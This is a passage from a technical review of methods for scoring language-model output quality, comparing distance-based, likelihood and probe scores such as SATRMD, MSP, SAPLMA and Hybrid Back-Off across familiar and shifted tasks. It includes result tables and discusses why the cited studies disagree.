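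Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good combination either. With Llama on SciQ, SATMD scored 0.385 and MSP 0.582, but the regression that used both scored only 0.178. With Gemma on MMLU, the two methods scored 0.657 and 0.784 separately but 0.320 combined. Using RMD instead of MD avoided both failures. One possible cause is that the regression minimizes the squared error of its quality predictions, which does not always produce the best ranking. Another is that refitting the Gaussians in the last step changes the distances after the regression has learned its coefficients.

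### What the labels contribute

The method uses its quality labels both to choose the reference tokens and to fit the regression. The choice of reference tokens matters because a Gaussian fitted to all the model's answers describes typical answers, including typical mistakes. Before any regression, restricting the reference to good answers raised the PRR of token-level distance by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the datasets where it helped most.

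The researchers kept only exactly correct answers on the five datasets where they could check this, and answers with an AlignScore above 0.3 on the others. The cut-off generally had little effect on performance, but on MedQUAD 0.3 was clearly better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, or 0.8, which excluded some correct ones.

On most datasets, the method performed only slightly worse with 200 to 500 labeled training examples than with the full training set, although SAMSum and MedQUAD needed more. The number of PCA components made little difference above five.

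A system with labels may not need distances at all, since a probe can learn from the hidden states directly. SAPLMA did clearly worse than the combined scores in the 2025 comparison, but Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they reran the methods in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained on 1,800 examples and used AlignScore to measure quality. The table compares their average PRRs on familiar tasks with the 2025 averages for the same datasets. The short-answer datasets are CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, and the long-output datasets are XSum, CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA.

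| Model and output length | Study | MSP | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short | 2025 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Llama, short | Rerun | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama, long | 2025 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama, long | Rerun | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Gemma, short | 2025 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
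| Gemma, short | Rerun | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, long | 2025 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, long | Rerun | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The rerun reproduced the results for likelihood and distance, but SAPLMA did far better than before. On long outputs, its PRR was 0.32, well above any distance-based score. On short answers, it slightly beat the combined scores with Llama but not with Gemma, where adding distance improved on MSP by at most 0.01.

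It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about SAPLMA. Both used a middle layer. The rerun averaged hidden states over the answer, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. Stacey and colleagues found that using only the last answer token worked almost as well on familiar tasks (0.57 against 0.58).

*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) offers further evidence that distance is not essential. It trains a regression on token probabilities and attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on the previous token when writing the next. With Llama 3 8B, the method's PRR on XSum under AlignScore was 0.223, compared with −0.153 for MSP. On CoQA, it scored 0.561, compared with 0.557 for MSP. SATRMD+MSP also improved a lot on XSum but little or not at all on short answers.

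Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, compared density scores with raw hidden states more directly. They used a simplified density that treats each hidden-state coordinate separately. They measured each coordinate's change from one layer to the next, then fitted one Gaussian to the changes for correct answers and another to those for wrong answers. The log-ratio of the two densities indicates which group a new answer resembles more. They trained one regression on these ratios and another on the raw hidden states, then combined each with the probability of the chosen answer. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on MMLU were as follows.

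| Model | Likelihood alone | With raw hidden states | With density ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.773 |

Converting hidden states into densities made almost no difference once the regression had labels. As in the 2025 results for Llama and Gemma, the gain depended on how weak likelihood was to begin with. It was large for Qwen, where likelihood performed poorly, and negligible for Llama, where it already performed well in this setup.

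For Llama, the density-based score had a correlation of 0.93 with likelihood. At that correlation, by the earlier formula for equally weighted sums, the weaker score must be about 0.96 times as strong as the better one to add anything. Ordinary MD, by contrast, was only weakly correlated with softmax uncertainty on ImageNet. Training a hidden-state score to predict correctness makes it more accurate but can also make it nearly redundant with a good likelihood score.

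Wrong answers can be a useful second reference, because an answer can be far from typical correct ones without resembling a mistake. For Llama, the density of correct answers alone had an AUROC of 0.798, and the ratio of the densities of correct and incorrect answers had 0.807. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tokens. It computes one MD to tokens from correct predictions and another to tokens from incorrect ones, then uses both to correct the model's confidence in each token before computing perplexity, which is the score for the whole answer.

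### Checking individual claims

Token-level distances can also score part of an answer, which a single distance for the whole text can't do. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this on individual claims in long texts by Mistral 7B Instruct. They replaced MSP with claim-conditioned probability, the likelihood score that ignores changes in wording and had worked well on biographies in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

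| Score | AUROC for false claims |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 |
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.620 |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.638 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.716 |
| Regression with both | 0.739 |
| HUQ with both | 0.750 |

Distance alone was much weaker than claim-conditioned probability, but combining the two in HUQ raised AUROC by 0.034, to 0.750. If we use each score's AUROC margin over 0.5 as a rough measure of its strength, the formula for the sum of two unrelated scores gives 0.757. This is close to HUQ's result, so the two signals seem to make largely different mistakes on claims. The improvement is modest and comes from one model.

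### The cost of a score

On Llama, HUQ-SATRMD added 5.3 percent to the running time and SATRMD+MSP added 7.6 percent. Methods that sample five answers added between 315 and 700 percent, with SAR the slowest. SAPLMA added 0.04 percent, and if its strong results in the rerun hold up, it is also better on long outputs.

The distances also take up memory. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so the covariance matrices for its 32 layers have about 540 million entries in total. RMD needs a second set for the background, which brings the total to about an eighth of the model's 8 billion parameters. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would halve this.

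Labeling will be the larger burden for many operators. The model must answer hundreds or thousands of prompts from the task, and a person or program must judge the answers. The supervised scores also depend on new inputs resembling the training examples, and their performance fell considerably when the researchers trained them on other tasks. Sampling methods need no such preparation and don't depend on this resemblance.

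## Combined scores on unfamiliar tasks, and distance as a weighting device

The combined scores that did best on large language models learn their weights from labeled answers, but an operator has no labeled answers for input that hasn't arrived yet. The learned weights may therefore be wrong for the outputs that distance is meant to detect.

### Leaving one dataset out

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their token-level scores on unfamiliar tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. They held out one dataset for testing and trained on 400 examples from each of the other ten, with AlignScore as the training target. They did this for five held-out datasets in turn, and used two quality measures for two of them.

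The table gives the PRRs. SATRMD+MSP is the regression, and HUQ-SATRMD is the rank-based combination. The last column shows HUQ-SATRMD's result when it was trained on examples from the same dataset it was tested on.

| Test dataset | MSP | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD, trained in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 | 0.486 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 | 0.297 |
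| MedQUAD, ROUGE | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 | 0.386 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 | 0.609 |

HUQ-SATRMD had the best mean rank of the eight scores, at 1.71, followed by MSP at 2.29 and SATRMD+MSP at 3.00. But its advantage over MSP came almost entirely from MMLU, with a little from SciQ. In the other five comparisons, it was within about 0.01 of MSP four times and 0.04 below it once. On MedQUAD under AlignScore, for example, HUQ-SATRMD had led MSP by 0.15 with in-domain training, but that lead disappeared when the task was unfamiliar.

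The MMLU result is hard to interpret. HUQ-SATRMD did much better there with no MMLU training examples than with 5,000, which suggests that its tuning is erratic. MSP was also much weaker on MMLU with Llama than with Gemma 2 9B, so a test on Gemma might have shown no gain.

SATRMD+MSP's PRR was less than half of MSP's on SamSum (under ROUGE) and on TruthfulQA. A likely cause is that raw probability varies little among long outputs, so the score depends largely on distance coefficients that the regression learned from other tasks.

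### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues built an evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, to test such scores under larger changes. They trained more than 2,000 probes in all. The in-domain rerun described earlier is the easiest of its five settings, which all use 1,800 training examples and the same six test datasets. For question answering, the training examples come from:

1. the test dataset itself (in-domain);
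2. nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each (leave-one-out);
3. MedQUAD alone (one dataset, same task);
4. three summarization datasets, with 600 examples from each (several datasets, different task);
5. SamSum alone (one dataset, different task).

For summarization, SamSum is the same-task dataset and MedQUAD is the different-task one. The next table gives the average PRRs on the three short-answer datasets, SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. MSP needs no training, so its result is the same in every setting. SAPLMA, the hidden-state probe, again uses a middle layer.

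| Model and score | In-domain | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SATRMD+MSP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama, HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama, HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Llama, SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
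| Gemma, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, SATRMD+MSP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, HUQ-SATMD | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Gemma, HUQ-SATRMD | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With Llama, HUQ-SATRMD fell from 0.61 in-domain to 0.47 in the leave-one-out setting and −0.08 after training on MedQUAD alone. At −0.08, it is slightly worse than withholding answers at random, even though MSP, one of its two components, reached 0.57 by itself.

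On unfamiliar short-answer tasks, the only combined score to beat MSP was HUQ-SATMD, with Llama in the leave-one-out setting (0.59 against 0.57). That lead is too small to rely on, and it reversed under both ROUGE (0.60 against 0.63) and exact match (0.66 against 0.69).

Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in length, subject and difficulty, so the settings do not form a strict scale of difficulty. Llama's combined scores performed worse after training on MedQUAD than after training on summaries, even though MedQUAD, like the three test datasets, consists of questions and answers. MedQUAD's answers are long medical explanations, whereas the test answers average about two words.

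### How a combination loses the value of likelihood

HUQ's weight and thresholds are tuned on the training data. If likelihood works poorly there, as it often does for long outputs, tuning will favor distance. The score will then also favor distance on short answers, even though likelihood works well for them. Leave-one-out training would reduce this problem because the training mix still contains some short-answer datasets.

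Results from Agnimo and colleagues make it doubtful that any preference among scores, once tuned on one task, would transfer well to another. They ranked their 46 uncertainty scores separately for each model and dataset. When they kept the model and changed the dataset, the rankings barely agreed, with an average Kendall's τ between 0.09 and 0.13. When they kept the dataset and changed the model, τ was between 0.30 and 0.71.

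Hidden states still contain information about correctness after a shift, but the relationship between the two changes from one dataset to another. Stacey and colleagues projected Llama's hidden states onto the two directions that best predicted AlignScore in the training data. On TriviaQA, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with AlignScore after in-domain training and 0.27 after training on summaries. On PubMedQA, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset still worked.

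Several design choices that hardly matter in-domain have large effects when the detector is tested on a task it wasn't trained on. SAPLMA's PRR, averaged over Llama and Gemma on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, was 0.58 with a middle layer and 0.52 with the last layer. When SAPLMA was trained on a different task, its PRR was 0.25 with the middle layer and −0.05 with the last. Using only the last answer token instead of averaging over all answer tokens lowered PRR by 0.01 in-domain but by 0.16 after the change of task.

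How SATRMD fits its regression may also contribute to its failures. It fits a linear regression to its distances after PCA. When Stacey and colleagues replaced SAPLMA's network with the same kind of model, the different-task PRR fell from 0.25 to 0.16, while a linear model trained by gradual adjustment reached 0.26. Distance features might therefore transfer somewhat better with another fitting method. More labels would probably help less, since quadrupling the training data raised SAPLMA's different-task PRR with Llama only from 0.30 to 0.32.

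Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a separate study, *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained probes on 19 sets of features, including SATMD with and without MSP, using five models and seven question-answering datasets. Adding output probabilities to hidden-state features reliably helped on familiar data, which supports combining the two, but the probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The features they identify as more robust include the probabilities of the top ten candidate tokens, which do not use distance.

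### Long outputs have no good fallback

On the three long-output datasets (XSum, CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA), MSP had an average PRR of −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma. Supervised scores worked well in-domain but were nearly useless elsewhere, with none exceeding 0.12 in any of the four shifted settings. Sampling several answers was not much better, since DegMat, which measures their agreement, averaged 0.10 and 0.07.

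Some of this failure may come from AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge answers in both training and testing. With Llama on PubMedQA, SAPLMA's PRRs under GPT-5 were 0.69 in-domain, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on other tasks. Under AlignScore, they were 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19.

The choice of judge matters because GPT-5 and AlignScore can favor different qualities in an answer. A probe trained on GPT-5's judgments scored −0.08 when AlignScore judged the same in-domain answers. On 50 pairs of XSum summaries, GPT-5 agreed with one person's preferences more than AlignScore did (0.52 against 0.32, where 0 is chance), but with so few pairs the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. These experiments used SAPLMA, so they don't show whether combined distance scores would recover in the same way.

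### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Vazhentsev and colleagues claim that their method generalizes well to out-of-domain data, although they also advise caution when using it outside the domain of its training labels. They base the claim on leave-one-out training, which is the mildest shift in ProbeDrift. Even in that setting, Stacey and colleagues found that HUQ-SATRMD scored about 0.10 lower than MSP on short answers for both models.

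The test datasets explain much of this remaining difference. The two leave-one-out tests have only one dataset in common, SciQ. MMLU supplied most of HUQ-SATRMD's gain in the 2025 study, but ProbeDrift used MMLU only for training. It tested on TriviaQA and CoQA instead, where HUQ-SATRMD had not beaten MSP even with in-domain training. The 2025 study also used about twice as many training examples, and it summarized the results by mean rank, which counts a lead of 0.001 as much as one of 0.3.

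The two studies' results differ even more for the plain probe. On SciQ, SAPLMA had a leave-one-out PRR of 0.091 in the 2025 study and 0.57 in ProbeDrift. Distance may therefore have looked robust in the 2025 study partly because the competing probe was weak. Comparisons with other work are also difficult, because no two of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

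### Hybrid Back-Off

Stacey and colleagues also propose Hybrid Back-Off, which combines SAPLMA with MSP and uses distance only to set their weights. They reason that a trained probe becomes unreliable on inputs far from its training data, while MSP doesn't depend on those data.

The system computes a new output's MD and finds its rank r among the MDs of the N training examples and the new output itself. The normalized rank is R = r / (N + 1), which is near 0 for the most familiar outputs and near 1 for the least familiar. The weights are

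weight of MSP = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight of the probe = 1 − weight of MSP

The combined score is the weighted sum of the output's ranks on MSP and the probe, each scaled from 0 to 1. At R = 0.25, MSP has a weight of 0.75 and the probe 0.25. At R = 0.9, MSP has a weight of 1 and the probe 0.

If an answer has a rank of 0.2 on MSP and 0.8 on the probe, its score at R = 0.25 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, but at R = 0.9 it is only 0.2. The answer looks safer when it is less familiar because the probe's rank no longer counts. If the two ranks were swapped, the score would rise from 0.65 to 0.8.

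The rule relies mostly on likelihood even for familiar input. If R is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe gets no weight for half of the outputs, and its average weight across all outputs is one-eighth. Its actual average weight is probably smaller, because new in-domain text tends to lie farther from a fitted Gaussian than the text used to fit it.

The results were as follows.

| Model and outputs | MSP, all settings | SAPLMA, in-domain | Back-Off, in-domain | Back-Off, leave-one-out | Back-Off, one dataset, same task | Back-Off, several datasets, different task | Back-Off, one dataset, different task |
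|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, short | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, long | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, long | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

For short answers, Hybrid Back-Off did not collapse as the earlier combinations did. In the three settings with the largest shifts, its PRR matched MSP's to two decimal places, presumably because nearly every output had an R above 0.5. Computing the distance therefore gave no advantage there over using MSP throughout. It did help on familiar tasks, where the rule beat both MSP and the probe for each model. In the leave-one-out setting, the rule beat MSP by 0.04 with Llama but trailed it by 0.03 with Gemma.

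The rule hurt performance on long outputs because it moved weight from a useful probe to a useless likelihood score. In-domain, PRR fell from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma. Stacey and colleagues designed the rule for short answers and say it does not generalize well to long ones.

They compared only one other version, which sets MSP's weight to R and the probe's to 1 − R. They used SciQ to choose between the two. On TriviaQA and CoQA with Llama, the simpler version had a PRR of 0.63 in-domain and 0.51 in the leave-one-out setting, while the chosen version had 0.66 and 0.59. MSP alone scored 0.57. Giving likelihood at least half the weight therefore mattered most under a mild shift, when distance alone doesn't eliminate the probe's contribution.

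Without a comparison against a mix with fixed weights, we can't tell how much of the in-domain gain comes from distance and how much from averaging a probe with MSP. The rule also ranks outputs by MSP and by the probe across the whole test set, so in deployment it would need a stored reference set, as the percentile-rank sum does.

### A sign of a bad output, or a guide to which score to trust

In the percentile-rank sum, a larger distance always worsens an output's score. This works only if unfamiliar input tends to produce bad output. Hybrid Back-Off instead relies on likelihood remaining reliable where the probe fails.

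The boilerplate summary in the earlier five-summary example has low perplexity and high RMD. A rule like Hybrid Back-Off, with perplexity as its likelihood score, would rely entirely on perplexity because the summary is far from familiar text, and so would rank it as the safest of the five. However, the same rule would avoid the rank sum's mistake on the 2014 news translations, which looked unfamiliar but were good.

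Which use is better also depends on what the reference text represents. In ProbeDrift, distance measures how far an output lies from the probe's 1,800 training examples. Llama and Gemma were probably pretrained on a lot of similar trivia and science text, so a question could be new to the probe but not to the model, in which case likelihood remains useful. The 2022 experiments measured distance from the summarizer's own fine-tuning data. Perplexity lost most of its value on unfamiliar input in those experiments, so backing off to it would have been the wrong choice.

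ProbeDrift scores each dataset separately, so it also could not show whether distance helps to distinguish good collections from bad ones, which is how the rank sum achieved its gain on translations. Hybrid Back-Off loses most of that gain in a mixed stream because it does not penalize high-probability outputs for being unfamiliar.

### Later tests of both uses

A system can also learn the weight from data. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, separate the question of when to trust a model from the question of what to predict instead. Their method applies to classifiers and to models that predict numbers, and it mixes the model's prediction with a fallback that the user specifies:

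prediction = T × model's prediction + (1 − T) × fallback

A small neural network computes the trust weight T, a number between 0 and 1, from the MD. The network is designed so that T can only fall as distance grows and approaches 0 at extreme distances. It learns from held-out familiar data alone, which is possible because some familiar examples lie farther out than others. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the farthest of these examples, performance on unfamiliar data usually dropped more than when they removed the same number at random.

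In the text experiment, a small language model predicted the scores of Amazon reviews and was then tested on reviews from Google Play, TripAdvisor and Yelp. The metric was the negative log-likelihood of the true scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Google Play | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| One constant adjustment to the model's uncertainty | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
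| Adjustment that grows with distance | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| TrustMix | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.47 |

Multiplying the model's uncertainty estimate by one constant, without using distance, achieved most of the improvement. Distance correlated only weakly with errors on these reviews, with rank correlations of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.09. On corrupted photographs of faces, where the correlation was 0.49, the loss was 7.63 with the constant adjustment and 1.57 with TrustMix.

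A learned weight might prevent some of Hybrid Back-Off's losses on long outputs, because fitting it on familiar data would show that MSP is useless for such outputs. It would not solve the problem far from those data, where TrustMix always reverts to its fallback and so performs only as well as the fallback does.

Other work from 2026 still uses distance as a sign of error, with some success. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests models that locate items on a computer screen. Subtracting the background distance improved the AUROC for every open-weight model and dataset, in one case from 0.386 with plain MD to 0.859 with RMD. Distance-based and probe methods were among the most stable in that benchmark. Agnimo and colleagues got poor results from both MD and RMD in tests on made-up answers, and they advise operators to check either method on their own task before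 using it.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studies language models that choose among listed options, and uses distance as a separate signal of input drift. It measures the nearest-neighbor distance from the text describing the situation to a pool of familiar inputs, leaving out the options so that changing them does not affect the distance. Other signals measure the model's uncertainty and whether its choice stays the same when the options are reordered. The system also monitors the stream of decisions for gradual or sudden changes. Its alarm thresholds are set so that at most 5 percent of simulated streams without a shift trigger an alarm.
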